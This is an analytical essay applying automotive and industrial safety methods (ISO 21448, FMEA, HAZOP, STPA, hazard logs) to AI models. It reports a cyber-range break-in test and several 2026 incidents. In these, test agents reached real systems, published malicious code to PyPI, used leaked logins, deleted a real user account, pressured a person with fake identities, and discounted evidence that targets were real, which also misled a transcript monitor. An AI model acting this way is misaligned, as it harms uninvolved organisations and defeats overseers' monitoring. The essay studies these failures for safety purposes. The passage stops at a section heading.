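A functional insufficiency has no effect until particular circumstances activate it. ISO calls these circumstances a triggering condition. For the missed pedestrian, the condition is the combination of the low sun, the pale coat and the box on the bicycle. The software then produces a wrong output, and the car continues towards her. Whether she is injured then depends on the rest of the scene, such as whether she can jump clear or a driver brakes.

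If a second sensor, such as a radar, detects the woman, the car may brake even though the camera has missed her. The radar helps less if its software discards slow-moving objects near the kerb. ISO therefore distinguishes weaknesses that lead to hazardous behaviour on their own from those that do so only in combination with another.

Engineers search for triggering conditions from both ends. They can start with a known weakness and work out what would expose it, or start with a situation such as fog and examine how the car would respond. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists glare, weather, electromagnetic interference and unusual road users as examples. The list of possible combinations has no natural end, so ISO also requires engineers to deal with scenarios they have not thought of. It sorts scenarios in two ways:

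| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | A harmless situation that nobody has tested |
| Hazardous | Tests show that the car misses people against a low sun | The loaded bicycle, before anyone has thought of it |

The aim is to shrink the bottom row. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that finding a hazard moves it from unknown to known, and reducing it moves it from hazardous to safe. To reduce a hazard, engineers might fit an infrared camera, limit automated driving to certain hours or speeds, or have the car hand control back to the driver.

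*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that it is not enough for a car to be safe under defined conditions, because someone must also keep it from operating outside them. A car with no driver would have to do this itself, for example by detecting that the sun was too low for its camera.

For unknown hazards, the main evidence is a long period of testing in which nothing bad happens. Suppose the acceptable rate of dangerous misses is one in 10 million kilometres. If the true rate is $r$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $d$ kilometres without a miss is $e^{-rd}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is acceptable, engineers need this chance to be no more than 5% at the acceptable rate:

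$$e^{-rd} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \ge \frac{3.0}{r} \approx 30 \text{ million km}$$

The car needs to drive about 30 million kilometres without a dangerous miss. The result applies only to roads and weather like those in the test, and a software update may mean starting again. The figure is also for the whole car. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO 21448 for suggesting that engineers of highly automated cars divide such a target among the components but being vague about how to do it.

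### AI components and the new editions

Neither standard explains in detail how to develop a component that learns its behaviour from data. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), was ISO's first attempt to fill that gap. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI model that estimates how full a car's battery is, and ISO 26262 to the surrounding vehicle function. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The paper did not need ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors, but an AI model that detects pedestrians would need all three documents.

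A simple monitor beside the AI model measures voltage and temperature and blocks the model's output if the battery approaches a dangerous state. The monitor is much easier to verify than the model, but it can ensure safety on its own only if it can intervene for every way the model could fail. A filter on a chatbot's answers has a similar role, but it can't detect dangerous text by measuring a physical quantity such as temperature.

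All three documents are under revision. A third edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* is at the draft stage, and a 12-week ballot on Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026. The draft still covers only malfunctioning behaviour, not nominal performance. The second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* is only a working draft, which ISO began studying in July 2026, and its scope is also unchanged. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. In October it registered the first parts of a new series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, on undesired behaviour due to "AI errors", a term that would not ordinarily include a model giving accurate help to an attacker.

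### A wrong answer about medicine

None of these standards applies to a chatbot, but we can test whether the concepts in ISO 21448 fit one. Suppose a parent asks a general-purpose AI model how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and the model recommends a dangerous dose. The servers are running normally, and the model's file is intact.

The terms of ISO 21448 fit this case well. The model may tend to confuse two strengths of the same syrup, which would be a performance insufficiency triggered by the parent giving only the brand name. Or the developer may never have required the model to ask for the child's weight before recommending a dose, which would be an insufficiency of specification. The hazardous behaviour is the wrong answer, and a pharmacist who spots the mistake has the same role as a driver who brakes in time.

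Developers can also measure how often the model gives dangerous answers. If doctors check its answers to 3,000 representative questions and find none that are dangerous, the calculation used for the car gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that the sample is representative is harder here than on a road, because people can ask a general-purpose model about anything. A developer could restrict the model to general health information, but the model would then have to recognise when a question went beyond that, as a driverless car must recognise a low sun.

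### A correct answer to an attacker

Suppose someone planning a poisoning asks the same model a chemistry question and gets a correct, useful answer. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse from its scope, so this example tests only whether the standard's concepts fit. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical ability, and here the model had all the ability it needed. The case fits only if someone adds a requirement to refuse such questions to the specification, or decides that the requirement should have been there from the start.

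Under ISO's definition, a specification is insufficient if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, even by leaving out a requirement. If a developer asked only for accurate answers, the specification could still be insufficient even though the answer was accurate. Somebody has to judge that giving the answer was hazardous behaviour, but cars require a similar judgment, because ISO defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", which crash tests cannot determine.

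Once the requirement exists, developers can use much of the method. An answer that should have been a refusal counts as a performance insufficiency in the model's safeguards, and the wording that got past them is the triggering condition. Testers can search for similar wordings, record which disguised requests succeed, retrain the model and test it again. The developer also has a stated duty, and an outsider can check whether the developer has met it.

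But someone must first know what the model should refuse. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 gives guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for insufficiencies of specification, which can arise when nobody knows what behaviour a situation requires. Testing a car can make up for some of this, because a near miss with a loaded bicycle alerts the engineers even if they had never considered loaded bicycles. A model's correct chemistry answer looks like a success in testing, and any harm may come months later where the developer never sees it, so specialists in weapons or poisons have to supply the missing requirement.

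The requirement also assumes that the model can tell which requests to refuse. The woman with the bicycle is a pedestrian whatever the driver intends, so a better camera could in principle recognize her. But a toxicology student and a poisoner can type the same question, and the model can't tell them apart from the text alone, however well it reads it. The developer can refuse both, answer both, or find out more about who is asking. Cars face a similar choice, since one that brakes for every shadow is also dangerous, but a shadow and a pedestrian are different objects that better sensors could in principle distinguish.

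Trouble-free testing is also weaker evidence of safety for an AI model. Thirty million kilometres of trouble-free driving are informative because pedestrians do not search for a coat that the car's camera cannot see. But an attacker can try one wording after another until something works, then use it every time. The failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to the attacker's chance of success.

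Finally, the requirement limits the model's behaviour without removing its ability. ISO 21448 treats the vehicle's behaviour as the hazard, so the matching entry for the AI model would be "gives help with poisons", and the list of hazards would omit the knowledge that makes this help possible. The developer can then overlook the option of training a model that never learns the dangerous chemistry, just as engineers who list only "high temperature" as a reactor's hazard can overlook the option of removing its source.

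## An AI model that can break into computer networks

Some AI models can now carry out a whole attack on computers themselves, whereas a model's answer to a chemistry question does no harm until somebody acts on it. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that AISI staff had built to be hard to attack. The models succeeded because they worked well, so engineers who look for hazards by asking what could fail may have trouble finding this one.

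### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated network where a break-in harms nobody. AISI describes its hardest range so far, which has no deliberately planted way in, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

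The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrator control of the research systems.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
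| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | 429 dollars |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 168 dollars |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

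Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate is $q$, the chance of twelve successes in a row is $q^{12}$. This chance is at least 5% only if

$$q \ge 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

The result therefore gives 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 78%, but only under the conditions of the test.

Those conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

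The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, so it was unlike most companies' networks. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker.

Progress before this had already been fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Two years before the April test, according to the technology news site The Decoder, the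 best models could barely handle beginner-level tasks.

The Astra models do not always succeed. The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

### The same ability in defence

Defenders also need to find flaws, and in 2026 several used AI models to examine PHP, a programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use. On 21 October the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that under the right conditions an attacker without an account could use either flaw to run code on a server.

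One of the two flaws was found in a 2024 security audit, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The PHP security team could not agree on a fix, partly because each option might break other software and partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code. Work on the fix stalled repeatedly. Then security researchers scanned PHP with tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 11 August 2026 a researcher at the company Calif reported both flaws. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, also found them. The foundation said these reports made the full impact clear, and fixing the problem became its security team's top priority.

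Frontier AI may have found the flaws before attackers did, as OpenAI said according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), but the fix took another ten weeks. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the fixes came out. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the fix. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete repair in October.

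*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses those attackers used were new, so the attacks were not yet the kind of original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy. Neither observation shows which side will benefit more in the long run, but the important point for a hazard analysis is that the auditor and the attacker use the same ability.

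### An analysis that lists only failures

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) of the function "find and exploit flaws when asked", the effects of each failure depend on who is asking.

| Failure mode | Effect when a company tests its own network | Effect when an attacker uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing | Flaws stay open, and the company believes it is secure | The attack goes nowhere |
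| Is wrong | Engineers waste time on a flaw that does not exist | The attempt fails and may alert the defenders |
| Is late | Attackers may find the flaw first | The company may already have fixed the flaw |

The middle column is a sound safety analysis. Each failure leaves the company less protected, so a model that fails less often protects it better. In the right-hand column, each failure protects the victim. The worst outcome, a successful break-in, has no row because the rows list failures and a break-in is the function working as intended.

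The scoring makes this worse. Many companies score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to work on first. Suppose the engineers assume that attackers will use the model. A failed attack does little damage and is easy to notice, so the failure mode "finds nothing" gets a 1 for severity and a 1 for detection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, so it gets a 10 for frequency and a product of 10. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed, so it gets a 1 for frequency and a product of 1. The scoring therefore gives lower priority to the model that can break into the network.

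A little algebra shows why better data would not help. Let $q$ be the chance that an attack succeeds, $H$ the harm if it does, and $h$ the harm from a failed attempt. The expected harm from one attempt is

$$E = qH + (1-q)h$$

FMEA covers only the second term. Suppose a successful attack costs the victim a million dollars and a failed one costs a thousand dollars in staff time. If the model never succeeds, the expected harm is a thousand dollars, and the FMEA includes all of it. If it always succeeds, the expected harm is a million dollars, and the FMEA includes none of it. As $q$ rises, the expected harm rises but the part included in the FMEA falls.

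There are exceptions. A clumsy attack can crash a hospital's computers when the attacker only wanted to copy a file. If $h$ is larger than $H$, the more capable model is less harmful in that attack, and the FMEA ranks the models correctly. A model can also cause harm without an attacker, by attacking a system that nobody asked it to attack.

An engineer could rewrite the function as "find and exploit flaws only for people with permission". Helping an attacker would then count as a failure, and so would a jailbreak that gets past the model's safeguards. But the poisoner's question needed the same kind of added requirement under ISO 21448, and somebody has to recognise the danger before they can write one. An engineer who starts with FMEA has no row that would prompt them to recognise that danger.

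#### Arguments from inability

An FMEA would list GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy as defects, but some AI safety researchers would treat them as evidence that the model is safe. Feakins and colleagues discuss a template for a "cyber inability argument", in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a serious attack. They criticise the template for citing evidence for a claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining how the evidence supports the claim.

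That missing argument matters because a model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the model itself. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). A developer who had relied on the first round of tests would have underestimated the models that failed for lack of a harness.

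#### Faults in other people's systems

These cases involve many faults, but none are in the models. The two PHP flaws and the mistake in the range's router were systematic faults in the sense of IEC 61508. An FMEA of the network could include "router set up wrongly" and trace its effect to an intruder reaching protected systems. An AI model's ability would then appear indirectly, as a higher chance that somebody exploits the fault.

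The PHP flaw from 2024 shows how much that chance can change. The fault stayed the same, but a weakness with no known use became one that let attackers take over a server. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, made a similar point about weaknesses in general when he warned about "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

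One new model can therefore put thousands of hazard analyses out of date in organisations that have never used it. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which responds to the Zero Energy result, warns that progress in AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Those organisations can repair their own faults, but only the developer can change what the model is able to do or decide who gets access to it.

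### Guide words

Chemical engineers often use a different technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team states what each part of a plant should do and then applies guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "late", "as well as" and "other than". For the reactor, "more temperature" prompts the team to consider a runaway reaction, and "no coolant flow" one of its causes.

For the function "find and exploit flaws when asked", the words "no", "less" and "late" give much the same results as the FMEA. The danger lies in too much ability, but the word "more" can capture it only if there is a normal amount or a limit to exceed, as there is with a reactor, whose design has a normal temperature and whose vessel has a limit. If a developer wants the model to find as many flaws as it can, no amount counts as more than intended.

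The guide words "other than" and "as well as" are more useful. They could prompt the team to consider a model that attacks a network other than the user's own, or one that breaks into a neighbouring system as well as the intended target. A HAZOP team is therefore more likely to notice misuse than an engineer with an FMEA table. The team still needs a statement of intent that specifies whose networks the model may attack. If the statement is only "find and exploit flaws when asked", a break-in carried out at an attacker's request is not a deviation.

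### Two entries in a hazard log

Once someone has recognised the danger, a developer needs to record it. Safety engineers use a hazard log, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a management tool for tracking the hazards an organisation must reduce. The organisation can link the log to a system that assigns this work. They think AI developers are well placed to keep such logs because developers already publish test results and accounts of the risks they have found.

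How the log labels a model that can break into well-defended networks changes the work that follows. One option is "hazardous event", which Feakins and colleagues use for weapons capabilities, though elsewhere in the paper they write of hazards posed by those capabilities.

| | Entered as a hazard | Entered as a hazardous event |
|---|---|---|
| What the entry describes | A lasting ability of the model | Something that happens at a particular time |
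| First thing to work out | Whether the model needs the ability, and who can reach it | How often the event happens, and what causes it |
| Likely measures | Removing or reducing the ability, then limiting access and adding safeguards | Barriers that make the event rarer or less severe |
| When the entry can close | When nobody can use the ability any more | When the event is rare enough to tolerate |

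Under Guide 51, GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability fits "hazard" better than "event", as weapons capabilities did, because break-ins have a frequency and the ability does not. The same ability can lead to many different break-ins, by criminals, by spies or by an agent acting without anyone's orders. If the log records the ability as the event, it has no obvious place for the break-ins.

Engineers could instead use the label "event" for the moment in training when a model gains an ability. This would give them a reason to test the model repeatedly during training. But the ability remains after the developer has recorded the event.

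The event label also leaves the threshold unclear. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, in which a system's goal differs from what its developers wanted, becomes a hazardous event only when it causes billions of dollars in damage, or when somebody could foresee a certain number of deaths. Under Guide 51, the misspecified goal can be a hazard from the start, and the size of the damage is a matter of severity.

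Feakins and colleagues used the label "hazard" and still examined the source of the danger, so the label need not mislead an analyst. In their example analysis, they trace weapons capability to the model's training data and conclude that developers cannot design it out completely because there is too much data. They then add two rounds of safety training and leave someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. They also criticise other AI safety researchers for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release and neglecting the choices that shaped it. An entry under "hazard" supports that criticism well, since engineers should try to remove a hazard before they build barriers around it.

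However, if developers had removed the ability, the models could not have helped with the PHP audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls many cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and holds that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders. A chemical company faces a similar choice when the reactive substance is also its product. It can keep less of the substance on site, just as an AI developer can offer the full ability only to security teams it has checked.

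The hazard label also makes better sense of AISI's decision to switch off the safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. The test would therefore be a badly flawed estimate of how often attackers will succeed with the public version, but it gives engineers the measurement of the hazard they need, just as they need to know the energy in a reactor's chemicals before they can size the vents. It also indicates what capabilities an attacker would have after getting past the safeguards or stealing a copy of the model.

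### Is the definition or the technique at fault?

A safety engineer could reply that functional safety can still represent this hazard, because the Guide 51 definition of a hazard already covers an ability to break into networks, and that FMEA is the wrong tool for finding it. An FMEA of a chainsaw would not list the moving chain either, because cutting is what the chain is for. Safety engineers identify the chain as a hazard first, then use FMEA to check the brake that stops it.

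This reply is largely right. The technique had this blind spot long before AI. An engineer can work in the same order for a model, first recording the ability as a hazard and then applying FMEA to the safeguards.

The definition is too broad to use alone. Ladkin objects that loose definitions would make every airline flight a hazard, and the same objection applies to a log entry that reads only "the model is capable". Developers can answer it by setting a specific threshold. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Neither condition requires a fault in the model. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch,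 and AISI said its own results supported the rating.

Identifying the hazard is harder than the reply suggests. A chemical engineer can look up how much heat a reaction releases before anyone builds the reactor, and a chainsaw's designer knows that it will cut. An AI developer learns what a model can do mostly by testing it after training, and a new harness can later change what the model can do. Developers therefore have to rely on capability tests where the engineer would use a table of chemical properties, and AISI's surprise at how quickly Zero Energy fell suggests that these tests are still rough. OpenAI allowed for some of this uncertainty before releasing Astra. When early tests showed strong performance, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, much as a careful chemist treats an unidentified liquid as toxic until tests show otherwise.

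## AI agents that entered real systems during tests

In 2026, AI models that companies were testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of real organisations uninvolved in the tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found four such incidents and describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information, the flag. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

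### The incidents

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. The testing company Irregular had built all the environments, and the models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

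The most serious case, in Anthropic's view, involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published harmful code on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the code within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

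Claude Opus 4.7 could not find its flag inside the test, but it found a real company with almost the same name as the test's fictional company. It downloaded the real company's user data and deleted an account. The model attacked this company in four separate runs.

An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet, and ran checks to find out whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of it and broke into an outside system, but stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

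In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another configuration mistake. It tried seven more times during the run. It also entered an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests by Irregular. Meta said a misconfiguration had let one of its models onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's service (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Google said that Gemini did no damage and stopped once it had determined that the systems belonged to real companies. The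 model reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

### Which causes were faults?

An investigator using the vocabulary of functional safety would want to know which of the contributing causes were faults.

| Contributing cause | Was it a fault? |
|---|---|
| The test environment had a path to the internet | Yes, because the people running the tests meant it to be closed |
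| A fictional company shared its name with a real one | Yes, a mistake in the design of the test |
| The command to abandon the task did not work | Yes |
| A target shut down after 24 hours while the agent kept running | No, the machine did what its settings required |
| The instructions did not say which systems were off limits | Only if somebody had required them to |
| The models could break into computers | No, the tests existed to measure this ability |
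| The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real | Disputed |

The open path to the internet was a systematic fault under IEC 61508, because it came from a mistake in setting up the environment rather than from worn hardware. Anthropic calls this mistake the proximate cause and believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

A misconfigured network cannot be the whole explanation, though. In August, AISI reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during its own tests, and according to ABC News, AISI had opened the connection on purpose. One agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 was involved in AISI's incident too.

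### Evidence the models discounted

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a mismatch between a model's conduct and what its developer intended). But by September it had found two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. Anthropic also said that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, given that they were based on what the models said they believed.

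The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output the original had received, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

Part of that gap could be reasonable, because the original model had been given a reason to doubt what it saw. Suppose an investigator starts with a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each new sign is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After $n$ independent signs, the odds that it is real are

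$$\frac{1}{99} \times 4^n$$

Four signs bring the probability to about 72%. Instructions can therefore justify ignoring the first few signs, but not hundreds of them. However, the calculation assumes that the signs are independent, and one very thorough simulation would explain all of them at once. Mythos 5 reasoned roughly this way. When outside scanners installed its code, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

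A second experiment makes the model's behavior harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the target was real. The added signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. If the model had gone ahead because of a false belief, correcting the belief should have changed what it did. The model gave up its original route in every replay only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

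These percentages come mostly from AI graders, and an edited transcript differs from a real run. Anthropic also looked for signs of unspoken doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers the results weak.

Opus 4.7 behaved differently. When Anthropic interrupted replays to question the model, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to be there 75% of the time. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from 69% to 23%, and a note from the test operator cut it to zero.

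### Malfunction, insufficiency or competence in the wrong place

A malfunction is a departure from the design intent, so whether Mythos 5 malfunctioned depends on what Anthropic intended. Anthropic says that Claude should behave appropriately even when other layers of defence fail, and Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released a version without this training, which its employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. An engineer could record the omission as a systematic fault in development, although Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

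Under ISO 21448, the same conduct could be a functional insufficiency, which doesn't require a fault. The triggering condition would be a task with no solution inside the test, combined with mixed signs about whether the environment was real. Anthropic had never tested that combination before releasing the models, so it was an unknown hazardous scenario. This reading fits Opus 4.7 well, because its instructions set no limits and it largely stopped when it learned that the company was off limits.

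The description "limit of performance" suits Mythos 5 less well, because the copies could recognise the evidence that the original had dismissed. But the result of another Anthropic experiment does look like such a limit. A reminder to stay within the test stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the model had just read it, but in 40% when three turns of the model's own activity came in between.

The remaining interpretation is that the models acted competently in the wrong setting. They did what the exercise asked, and the same break-in would have counted as a success on a simulated machine. McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, takes a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, treating the incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as containment problems. According to i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test*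 (2026), Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned either, although Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the incidents showed the importance of training models "to behave responsibly".

Gemini's case best fits the idea that the setting was the only problem, because by Google's account the model stopped when it learned where it was. But Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a company it had described as real. For Mythos 5, the experiment with added signs of reality also counts against that idea.

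### Accidents as inadequate control

An engineer can make the next test safer without settling which reading is right. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the engineer Nancy Leveson's account of accidents. In that account, people, software and rules keep a system safe by holding it within certain constraints. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, whether or not any part has failed.

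For example, suppose the chemical reactor's control computer holds every valve still whenever an alarm sounds, so that operators have time to investigate. A gearbox's low-oil alarm sounds just after the computer has started the inflow of chemicals but before it has increased the coolant. The computer holds both valves where they are, and the reactor overheats even though the alarm, the valves and the program all worked as specified.

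Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose STPA for this reason in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They decided against fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could have caused it, because such methods miss dangers that arise from how parts interact. Fault trees also assume a clear triggering event, which may not exist when people lose control of a system gradually.

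#### The four steps

The first step is to list the losses and hazards. For a hacking test, one loss is damage to an organisation outside the test. The hazard is that the agent acts on a system whose owner has not agreed. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the agent must act only on systems whose owners have agreed.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Here the test operator gives the agent its instructions and can stop the run. The network boundary blocks traffic to the internet. The operator controls the agent, but the agent is also a controller because it sends commands to other machines. The operator gets information back from logs, and the agent gets it from the machines' replies.

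The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* lists four types, which give these results for the test:

| Type | The boundary blocks the internet | The operator stops the run | The agent attacks a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent reaches real systems | The agent continues for hours inside a real company | No hazard, only a lower test score |
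| Provided, and causes a hazard | The block also cuts off the operator's logs | Harmful code stays online with nobody assigned to remove it | The machine belongs to an outsider |
| Wrong time or order | The block starts after the agent has got out | The operator acts after outsiders have installed the code | The agent attacks before checking who owns the machine |
| Wrong duration | The block lapses during a long run | The operator pauses the run but resumes it too soon | The agent continues after learning that the owner is an outsider |

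The last column includes the successful break-in, which the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) of a hacking model left out. Analysts using STPA also look for cases where providing an action is dangerous, and a successful attack on the wrong machine is clearly one.

In the fourth step, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. Many of these explanations, called loss scenarios, involve a wrong "process model", which is a controller's understanding of the thing it controls. Here, the operator wrongly believed the network was sealed, and the agent got the same belief from its instructions. Because they shared this mistake, the agent's process model could not serve as a check on the operator's.

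#### Causes a fault list would miss

The 24-hour shutdown is one example. The target machine shut down as configured and the agent continued its task, but the combination left the agent searching for a machine that no longer existed. STPA would classify the shutdown as a control action provided in the wrong order, because the operator should have stopped the agent first.

Another factor is the lack of a way to quit. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. A fault list would include the early Opus 4.6's broken command, but not the absence of a quit command that nobody had thought to provide.

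Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested whether one of its AI monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have detected the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. In STPA's terms, the monitor was a controller whose feedback came from the agent it was supposed to check.

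All this is easier to see afterwards. An analyst working before the tests would have had to include the right people and machines in the diagram, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different ones. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and an analyst could miss that cause by merging them into a single "operator", as the diagram above does. Some evidence suggests that STPA works in advance. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google estimated that fixing these beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

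### What STPA leaves out

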